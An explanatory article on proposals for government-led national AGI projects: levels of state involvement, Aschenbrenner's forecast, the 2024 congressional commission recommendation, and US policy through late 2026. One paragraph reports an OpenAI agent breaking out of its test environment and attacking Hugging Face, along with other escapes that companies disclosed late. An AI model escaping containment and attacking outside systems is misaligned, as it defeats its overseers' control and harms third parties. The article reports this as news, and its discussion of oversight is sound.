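# Government-Led National Projects to Build AGI: Proposals, Means and Risks

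## What a national AGI project would be

A national AGI project is a programme that a government funds and directs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all cognitive fields. It is often called a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb in the Second World War. Others prefer to compare it to the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. No government has announced such a project since, and much of the public debate concerns programmes that resemble it only in name.

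### The basic terms

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how a government might run such a project with less danger, uses the definition of AGI above. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that a US project would probably aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, which they describe as AI much smarter than expert humans across all cognitive domains. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, and they think such a project would be extremely dangerous. They describe one likely route in which the project reaches AGI and continues past it. The project first automates AI research, and the automated researchers then build better successors, which do the research even faster.

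The word "superintelligence" is ambiguous because President Trump has taken to calling all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. When Meta's chief AI officer warned in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he meant self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds, not AI in general.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable models of the day. A model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in small steps as the model processes enormous quantities of text and other data. The whole process is called a training run. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without paying for the run, so security comes up early in any argument for state involvement.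 Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined foreign states without government help.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models. It is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about three thousand years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running constantly would take about four months. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that inference, which means running finished models for customers, takes less than 40 percent of frontier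 developers' computing power.

Frontier AI looks more like heavy industry than like software. According to jhallard's newsletter essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, three or four private organisations can build state-of-the-art models, and they control land, buildings, electricity grid capacity and their own gas turbines. A government that wanted an AGI project would have to acquire the same things or take over the use of theirs.

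A megaproject costs billions of dollars, takes years, employs thousands of people and aims at one large result, such as a dam, an undersea railway or a Moon landing. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about half a percent of US gross domestic product in their peak years, according to Barnett and Scher. Private money can also pay for megaprojects. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, put private funding in the frontier AI industry at more than $1 trillion. A national AGI project would add state funding and direction to an industry of that size.

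### A ladder of state involvement

States can take part in AI development without running it. The forms of involvement can be ranked by how much say they give the state over what gets built, and a state with more say usually pays a larger share of the cost.

| Rung | What the state does | Who decides what to build | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and shared computers | Pays for other people's research and lends them machines | The researchers, within the programme's themes | Whoever did the work |
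| Purchase contracts | Buys models or services | The company | The company |
| Joint venture | Puts in money, sites or power beside companies | Both, by agreement | Both, by agreement |
| Single state-directed project | Gathers frontier work into one programme | The state | The state, or contractors under its orders |
| Full state ownership | Takes over developers or founds its own | The state | The state |

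**Grants and shared computers.** One example is the Genesis Mission, a US programme led by the Energy Department that applies AI to science. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 of its projects by July, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The department announced another $159 million in project awards in October, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). Companies also provide computing power to the state. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of it to the mission, according to Townhall.

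**Purchase contracts.** The Pentagon is a customer of Anthropic, and the two had a dispute early in 2026. Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified systems, but it refused to support mass surveillance of Americans at home or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the dispute as one about who draws the line between lawful, safe use and strategic needs. A purchase contract does not settle that question. The buyer can negotiate terms or switch suppliers, but the contract alone gives it no right to decide what the company trains next.

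**Joint ventures.** The clearest example is still only a proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership among allies that would concentrate frontier training runs in one computing cluster, with several decision-makers involved. According to the paper, this partnership would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company on its own, and having several decision-makers would help guard against misuse.

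Minority shareholdings resemble joint ventures but give the government much less control. The US government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and in July 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed proposing a 5 percent government stake in his company, as Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* recounts. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* bases its count on an analysis by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. A stake of 5 or 10 percent gives the state a share of the profits and perhaps a hearing from management, but it does not put officials in charge of research.

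**A single state-directed project.** Hastings-Woodhouse examines the case in which the US government centralises AGI development in one project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. She also explains how the government might do this without buying any AI companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel companies to accept contracts required for national defence, and gives him some control over the distribution of scarce materials and services. A government project could use these powers to claim so much of the available compute that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, though the companies would remain privately owned. It is contested whether the Act allows this, especially without the agreement of Congress and the courts.

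**Full state ownership** is nationalisation in the ordinary sense, the transfer of private assets to the state. *Soft Nationalization* argues that it is unlikely in the United States. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion when the essay appeared, their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their business, and American policymakers have for decades preferred private competition to public management. A reader commented that these obstacles apply in normal times, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find ways around the law and the expense. A reply defending the essay distinguished ownership from control and said that Washington probably wants control only over certain uses, such as cyber operations and weapons. The reader seems right that a government could take ownership in an emergency, but the reply better explains why it might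 not choose to.

Some people also support public ownership for reasons that have little to do with weapons or rivals. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) argues for "public AI", meaning systems that the public can use, that are publicly funded or provided by public bodies, and that are accountable to the public through those bodies. Their technical goals could be quite modest, and supporters expect them to struggle against private products in some areas.

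Under the definition at the start of this section, state-directed projects and full government ownership both count as national AGI projects if the goal is AGI. A joint venture counts only if the government makes the final decisions. Grants and purchases do not count, regardless of size.

A government can use regulation to gain a great deal of control over private developers without funding or directing any research. *Soft Nationalization* takes its title from this process, in which the state adopts one policy after another as its worries grow. The Cairo Review divides the likely American sequence into stages. The government first demands information through reports and tests, then attaches conditions to training runs and releases. In the last stage, it introduces classified development work, priority access to chips and power, and secure sites for selected models, and the result differs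 little from a state-directed project. The government may already have tried the second stage in 2026, when it had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model over a reported way around the model's safeguards, although no settled procedure existed for such an order.

### One label on several rungs

People have used the Manhattan Project's name for nearly every level of government involvement in AI. The Genesis Mission funds scientific projects, but CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* repeats a comparison by the news agency UPI to both the Manhattan and Apollo projects. A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and lists the mission first among the executive orders it describes. The site describes the mission as a science initiative that joins 15 federal agencies with industry,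 universities and the national laboratories, but a reader who took "Manhattan Project" in its older sense would suppose that the government was building a superintelligence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is at the other end. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast that the US government would organise a crash programme to build superintelligence. *Soft Nationalization* interprets him as predicting that the state will consolidate and nationalise all existing frontier research. The congressional commission's phrase specifies a goal, AGI ahead of rivals, but not who would own the result. Barnett and Scher's "US National Project" covers several points on this range, since the government might nationalise developers, set up its own project or back one company as its champion.

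Two people can both support a "Manhattan Project for AI" and want quite different things, such as research grants or an end to private frontier development. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) also argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Who would direct the work, who would hold the model weights, and whether AGI is the aim at all are more useful than the label for understanding a proposal.

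### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies are doing the work to build AGI, and they pay for it. The Cairo Review wrote in mid-2026 that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization", and later events have not changed that. A presidential order in June invited developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, but did not require it. In late September the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which independent auditors will check whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

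In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its reported task is to coordinate rather than to build AI. The Force is to manage the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should take, as Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports. The federal government's role therefore remains formally open until early 2027. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which could be used to argue for almost any rung.

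China has much stronger means of coercion but has not used them to take over its AI developers. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering", in which Beijing shapes what companies do through model registration, procurement, compute allocation and informal guidance from officials. The article attributes this restraint to the risk that a seized laboratory would lose the engineers and commercial drive that made it worth seizing. Chinese policy documents give this explanation some support, since they dwell on pay, talent and help for private firms.

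A secret project is harder to rule out. Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is difficult to hide, but Barnett and Scher list the detection of hidden projects among the questions that still need research. They suggest that a training run might be detectable from a nearby power grid. As of late 2026, no government has disclosed a dedicated AGI project, and there is no public evidence of one.

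### Four questions

Whether a country should want to change this depends on four questions.

To build AGI, a government would need chips, electricity, the legal authority to direct their use, and researchers, who now work for AI companies and could decline to move. An organisation that can build bombs or rockets does not necessarily know how to train models.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each succeeded with peak spending of half a percent of GDP. A national AGI project might need a larger share if it had to outspend private companies already working toward the same goal, which neither earlier project had to do.

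Barnett and Scher think that a national AGI project would alarm other countries, and that China might speed up its own work or threaten sabotage. Supporters answer that the race already exists and that the danger is losing it.

A single national project might guard its weights better than several companies do, and it could stop without losing the lead to a domestic competitor. But it would also put a very powerful technology under one chain of command, and if its purpose is to build AGI first, the people in charge may be reluctant to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse, who wants to make such a project work, warns that without enough caution and security it could damage national security more than the status quo would.

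## How the Manhattan Project and Apollo entered AI policy

People compared AI with the space race years before anyone in Washington asked for an AI Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 shocked the United States into founding its space agency, NASA, within a year and, in 1961, promising a Moon landing. A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's success that frightens a country into spending.

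### Sputnik, the Moon and the highways

Early comparisons between AI and the space race described China as the country alarmed by a rival's advance. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment and likened the plan to President Kennedy's Moon speech. Beijing mostly set targets and steered public money towards universities, local governments and private firms. This fits the lowest rung on the ladder of state involvement, grants and shared computers, though it came with more official guidance than American grants usually carry.

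AI companies made such comparisons too. In a 2019 conversation that the New York Times recounted in 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the Manhattan Project was on the scale his company aspired to.

In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the early case for large-scale public spending on AI. Congress created the temporary commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission asked for $40 billion to expand AI research, which it called a "modest down payment for future breakthroughs", according to VentureBeat. It expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in the following years. It wanted the federal government to keep doubling its AI research budget until it reached $32 billion in 2026, triple the number of national AI research institutes, and give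 a green card to everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university.

The commissioners modelled their proposal on the interstate highways of the 1950s, which the government paid for and anyone could use. Here too, the proposed means were grants and shared computers, with some government purchasing. The commissioners also warned that consolidation in the AI industry was harming American competitiveness by stifling competition and worsening the brain drain, which sets them apart from those who want to gather all frontier work into one programme.

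The commissioners concluded that the United States could lose its military technical superiority to China within a decade, and they wanted American chipmaking to stay two generations ahead. Congress enacted part of their chip agenda in 2022, with subsidies and a 25 percent tax credit for factories. Several commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from such spending, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The members from Microsoft and Google abstained from two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest.

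### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, contains the most developed version of the Manhattan Project comparison. He mainly predicted a government project, and he also thought it necessary.

He estimated that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were getting about three times more out of the same computing power each year. Together, these gave roughly a tenfold annual increase in effective computing power. Between 2019 and 2023, growth of this kind had taken OpenAI's models from what he called a preschooler's level to that of a bright high-school student. He thought a jump of similar size by 2027 could plausibly produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher. That was his working standard for AGI, which is narrower than ability across all cognitive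 fields.

Companies would then go from automated AI research to superintelligence, a route that Barnett and Scher later described. Aschenbrenner expected this to be quick because automated researchers might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

He expected superintelligence to be as decisive in war as nuclear weapons had been, and thought that even a short lead could settle a conflict. He thought China could still compete by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American model weights and research secrets. He judged the AI companies' security far too weak to stop a determined intelligence service.

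He argued that only the state could provide the necessary protection. He also found it implausible that officials who understood what was coming would leave it to a start-up. A secure lead would also help with safety, because the leading country could use some of that lead to make the systems controllable. He concluded that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

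Aschenbrenner left the legal form of the project open. He imagined that defence contracts might bind cloud companies, AI developers and the government into a joint venture, which the companies would enter more or less voluntarily. The core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would be asked for enormous sums. Although this would formally be a joint venture, he expected the national security state to be in charge, which makes it in practice a single state-directed project.

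The earlier steps in Aschenbrenner's argument are predictions about technology that can be checked over time. The last step, which depends on how officials react, is the easiest to reject. An official could accept everything he wrote about capabilities, China and espionage, and still prefer to help companies guard their weights and test their models while leaving research in private hands. The US government has so far stayed much closer to that approach.

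### The label reaches Washington

In July 2024, a month after the essays appeared, the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, had drafted an executive order on AI. The order would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. It would also have ordered an immediate review of regulations the drafters considered burdensome and created industry-led agencies to evaluate models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The Trump campaign did not adopt the draft as its policy.

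The government would probably have carried out such projects through grants and purchase contracts, since the drafters wanted industry to lead even evaluation. Nothing in the reported plan amounted to a state takeover of frontier research. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he signed an order that sought to remove barriers to AI development but did not include the Manhattan Projects.

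By then, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended to Congress a programme aimed at AGI itself. The Sputnik comparison also returned that January, with the roles reversed. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply, the American investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's Sputnik moment.

Gibbons recounts that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Wright was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which the government had built for the original project. He was describing a race among companies and countries, and no state programme to build AGI accompanied the remark. That spring his department began seeking companies to build AI data centres on its land, including at Oak Ridge. This joint venture covers sites and electricity, and the companies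 still decide what to train.

The comparison entered an official programme on 24 November 2025, when Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), he described America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Wright added Apollo the same day, saying in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) that the country's brightest minds and industries had answered the call "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission" and that the country was calling on them again.

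The order's comparison covers only urgency and ambition. The mission's leaders announced a goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and their work is on the lowest rung of the ladder. Commentators have used the comparison more loosely. *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) is about the mission and a White House campaign to take control of science away from its established institutions, which has little to do with building a bomb or an AGI.

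### What the comparison does for its users

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had deadlines. American scientists wanted to build the bomb before Germany did, and Kennedy wanted a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s. Invoking these projects therefore implies that ordinary procedure is too slow. The order drafted in 2024 made use of this implication by putting its "Manhattan Projects" next to a review of regulations.

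Citing the two programmes also makes large sums sound normal. Advocates can tell a legislator who balks at spending tens of billions of dollars on computers that the country has spent on this scale before and was glad it did. The 2021 commission's phrase "down payment" had a similar effect, because a down payment commits the buyer to further instalments.

Of the two analogies, only the Manhattan Project implies secrecy, since NASA broadcast the Moon landing to the world. Secrecy matters a great deal to Aschenbrenner, who retells how the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite badly and given up on it, and publication might have corrected them. Aschenbrenner sees the algorithms inside AI companies as today's equivalent of those measurements. Apollo better suits a speaker who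 wants openness or simply public enthusiasm.

In every version of the analogy, China also replaces Germany or the Soviet Union as the rival, which encourages listeners to assume that there is a finish line and that coming second means defeat.

People who oppose an AI race can also use nuclear history, citing the danger of the bomb without calling for a crash programme like the one that built it. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has won out over at least fifty others for AI, and she notes that supporters of international control use it as well. They borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

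### Super Intelligence and the autumn of 2026

At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, Trump told nearly two dozen technology leaders that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". He said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he was referring particularly to China. His remarks kept the Manhattan Project comparison's emphasis on urgency and a rival, but the accord involved neither public money nor state direction.

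Six executives signed this White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
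- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories acknowledged that governments might later write these steps into law. For now nobody can enforce them in court, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended without signing, as did the founder of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

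The accord is a promise about how private companies will supervise themselves. The state neither pays for research nor buys anything under it, so the accord falls below the lowest rung of the ladder.

Trump signed the renaming order the same day. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites and reports. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include software that makes predictions or recommendations. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

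Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the Force to the renaming order, but the order does not mention it. The founding statement is Trump's post, reprinted by RedState (2026), in which he asked the Force only to coordinate. He did not mention building or training models, and he gave the Force no budget. Jay Clayton leads it jointly with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

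The Force has kept to that brief. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. This started its 120-day clock, so the deadline falls around 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's council of science advisers to report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use applications, and risks to human control of the models. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

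Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system through which AI developers warn the government of breaches and hacks. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and companies had disclosed other escapes weeks or months late. The Force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but have not explained what would happen to a company that delayed.

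The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and to be the department's contact with Clayton's group, the Force. On 12 November the Force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical industries to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

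On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor of its choice by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have held the first meeting of its board committee.

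## The 2024 congressional commission recommendation

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, put an AGI programme first among the 32 recommendations in its annual report. The proposal was much closer to a national AGI project than the White House accord of almost two years later, which left AI research in private hands.

### An adviser without powers

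Congress created the commission in October 2000. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade terms. It approved both, but wanted someone to watch China and the executive branch. The leaders of the two parties in the House and Senate each choose three of the twelve commissioners, who usually hold six hearings a year. A Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing.

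The commissioners cannot spend public money, give orders to agencies or introduce bills. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says the commission generally takes a hard line on China and that its recommendations often lead to no action.

According to the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commissioners heard 59 expert witnesses for the report, and all twelve voted to submit it. They marked ten of its recommendations as the most important. Because the report also covered Taiwan, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods, the unanimous vote doesn't show how strongly each commissioner felt about AGI.

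### The goal, the definition and the contracts

The commissioners wanted Congress to "establish and fund" a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". "Racing" implies that there is a rival and that success means getting there first. "Acquiring" is vaguer because, in American government usage, it includes both buying and developing, so the state could build AGI itself or pay a company that had built it.

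The commission's definition of AGI is inconsistent. The commissioners wrote that AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched competent professionals in every domain would meet the first standard, but it would not meet the second until it beat the best mathematician, lawyer and chess player alive. The second standard is close to what other writers call superintelligence.

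Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who published a critique of the report on the day it appeared, pointed out this ambiguity and said it was unclear what achieving the goal would mean. The commissioners may have meant the first half as a minimum and the second as a prediction of what would follow. But a programme needs a clear end point, and under the stricter reading the government would have to continue well past human-level AI. A commission research paper from March 2026, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), still uses the 2024 definition in its glossary of AI terms.

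The commissioners then recommended two specific actions to Congress. One was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign funded multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally approves money one year at a time, and agencies generally may not promise money that Congress has not yet approved. A multiyear contract gives a company that is deciding whether to build a data centre some assurance that the government will still be paying in later years, and lenders will often finance construction on that basis.

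These are purchase contracts, the second rung on the ladder of state involvement. The commissioners didn't ask Congress to take over companies, move researchers or stop private AGI work, although the Manhattan Project label suggests a state-directed programme. Officials could write contracts that gave them considerable control, or simply buy computing time.

### How a DX rating works

The other action was for Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules for giving government orders priority under the Defense Production Act. Most rated defence orders carry the lower rating, DO. When orders conflict, a supplier must put DX orders ahead of DO orders, and both ahead of orders from ordinary customers. For a defence programme, only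 the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary can approve a DX rating. Contracting officers then write it on the programme's orders.

Suppose an American factory makes 10,000 AI chips a month and has already sold its next six months of output to cloud companies. A contractor for the AGI project places a DX-rated order for 20,000 chips, to be delivered within three months. The contractor must sign the order and include the rating, the delivery date and a statement that the priority rules apply.

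The manufacturer has ten working days to accept or reject the order. If it normally sells such chips and the buyer agrees to its usual terms, it must accept. It can't refuse because cloud companies ordered first, and it can't charge the project more than it charges comparable customers. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can.

Over the three months the factory makes 30,000 chips, of which 20,000 now go to the project. The cloud companies get 10,000 instead of the 30,000 they expected, and the last of them wait two months longer than planned. The Defense Production Act protects the manufacturer if the cloud companies sue over the delay. If the contractor had asked for delivery in nine months, their orders would not have been delayed, because the rules require a supplier to rearrange its schedule only as much as is needed to meet the delivery date. The factory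 could have filled its existing orders in six months and made the project's chips in the next two.

The manufacturer must put the same rating on its own orders for memory chips, packaging and materials. Its suppliers must do the same, so the priority reaches companies that have never dealt with the government.

The rating binds only suppliers in the United States, while the most advanced AI chips have depended heavily on factories in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The government could use the rating to claim chips that an American company was about to sell to someone else, but it couldn't order a Taiwanese factory to make more.

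A DX order also has no precedence over other DX orders. President Kennedy gave Apollo a DX rating in 1962, and the Pentagon gave one in 2007 to armoured vehicles that protected soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs. Other holders include missile defence and the Columbia-class nuclear submarine. These are all particular missions or pieces of equipment, whereas the AI "ecosystem" is an industry that might include chips, transformers, cooling equipment and gas turbines. If several AI companies placed DX orders for the same chips, they would again have to queue with one another, ahead of hospitals, carmakers and most of the armed forces.

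The rating provides no money and does not change ownership. The buyer pays for the chips, so the commissioners also needed the contracts.

### Missing details

The commissioners did not give even a rough budget, name an agency to lead the programme, or set a deadline. They mentioned the secretary of defense only as the official who would assign ratings. They did not say whether the government or the companies would own the resulting model, who would hold its weights, or whether companies outside the programme could keep pursuing AGI.

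The recommendation also contains nothing about safety. It has no tests that a system must pass before the next training run, no plan for keeping the system under human control and no conditions for stopping. Lovely noted in passing that the commissioners wanted a militarised race but had no plan for controlling what came out of it. Congress could have added such conditions in a bill, but the commissioners didn't suggest this. The only standard they set for the contracts was a pace and scale that fits "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".

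The recommendation's brevity doesn't fully excuse its vagueness, because the same commission was much more specific a year later, when it proposed a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would operate. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) specifies how the government should choose the operator, which weapons the factory should not make, and that it should favour systems the armed forces could field within 12 to 24 months. The AGI recommendation reads more like an attempt to get Congress to adopt a goal.

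### Is China racing?

On the day of publication, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

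In their published findings on AI, the commissioners say that China is making rapid advances and noteworthy investments, including for military uses such as unmanned systems and decision-making, but is "having mixed success". They found the United States ahead in chips, total computing power and models, while each country had some advantages in data. Chinese efforts to build advanced models included government-led ones and others that the commissioners called "ostensibly private". The findings do not mention AGI.

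The commission's hearing on emerging technologies, which Helberg chaired with Michael Wessel, covered similar topics. A witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, testified about Chinese AI investment, the institutions behind its commercial development, and the government's AI rules. This evidence is relevant to whether China can compete, but reveals little about whether Beijing has made AGI a goal.

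Lovely's evidence about Chinese intentions is thinner than his case against the report. He relied partly on China's 2017 AI plan, whose targets for the size of its AI industry looked to him like ordinary industrial ambition. One reader replied that a 2017 document says almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately want after ChatGPT, and that if the government had decided to race, it probably did so recently. Lovely answered that he had also cited newer material, and that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. That last argument depends on how well the commission searched. Lovely also listed technical errors in the report, such as references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a "closed model". These errors are embarrassing in a document that recommends a national AI programme, but they don't show that the report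 is wrong about China.

The commissioners might also have had evidence they couldn't publish. Executive agencies and intelligence officials gave them classified briefings, and the commissioners put some of what they learned in a classified annex. But neither the public findings nor Helberg's remark mentioned secret evidence of an AGI race.

Later research mostly supports Lovely on the narrower point. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) contrasts Washington, where people sometimes frame AI policy as a race to AGI, with Beijing, where discussion centres on economic and industrial applications. It also expects Chinese AI to remain at least a close second to American AI, with considerable state help. The commission's March 2026 paper similarly describes Chinese companies using open models in factories and gathering industrial data there, an advantage that controls on training chips might not prevent.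 A country can be a formidable AI competitor in this way without trying to build AGI. The 2024 report cannot settle whether China has a secret AGI project.

The commissioners could also have made an argument that doesn't depend on Chinese intentions. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the USCC's report, says that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favour. Anyone who believes this about AGI would want the United States to have it first even if China were doing very little. But this argument gives much less reason to hurry or to accept risks for the sake of speed. Because the commissioners chose the word "racing", they needed to show that somebody else was in the race, and they didn't do so in public.

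### What came of it

Congress has neither established the programme nor voted money for it, and no bill to do so seems to have made headway. In February 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, about the proposal. The interview's introduction noted a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China, while neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. This appetite did not lead to support for an AGI programme. Trump invoked the Manhattan Project that November for the Genesis Mission, but the mission's aim was scientific productivity.

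The commission's second recommendation of 2024, that Congress end the duty-free exemption for parcels worth less than $800, fared much better. Trump ended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025, and Congress voted that July to repeal it from 2027. Ending the exemption takes a few lines of law and brings in revenue, whereas an AGI programme would need a budget, an agency and many decisions that the commissioners had left open.

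In 2025 the commission chose a different technology. It asked Congress to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, meaning an American advantage in quantum computing for code-breaking and encryption, drug discovery and materials science. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems that ordinary computers can't, and a sufficiently powerful one could break much of today's encryption. The proposal includes a deadline, specific applications and a new institute for quantum software, but it still gives no amount beyond "significant funding".

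The commissioners were also more careful in their claims about China. They wrote that, for the purposes of the recommendation, they presumed China was racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Readers can see that this is an assumption and decide whether they share it. If the commissioners had written the same about AGI in 2024, much of Lovely's criticism would have lost its force.

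The commission's public recommendations for 2025 do not include an AGI programme. Its AI proposals include tracking technology in advanced chips and letting Chinese customers rent certain chips through the cloud instead of buying them. One recommendation, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is classified, so the public can't tell whether it repeats the AGI proposal.

The USCC's latest *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November 2026, with Schriver now chairing the commission and Kuiken as vice chair. None of its ten chapter titles mentions AGI, although one chapter covers China's attempt to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the 30 recommendations and doesn't mention an AGI programme either. The summary is short enough that it could leave out a minor proposal, but it would be less likely to leave out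 one that the commissioners had again put first.

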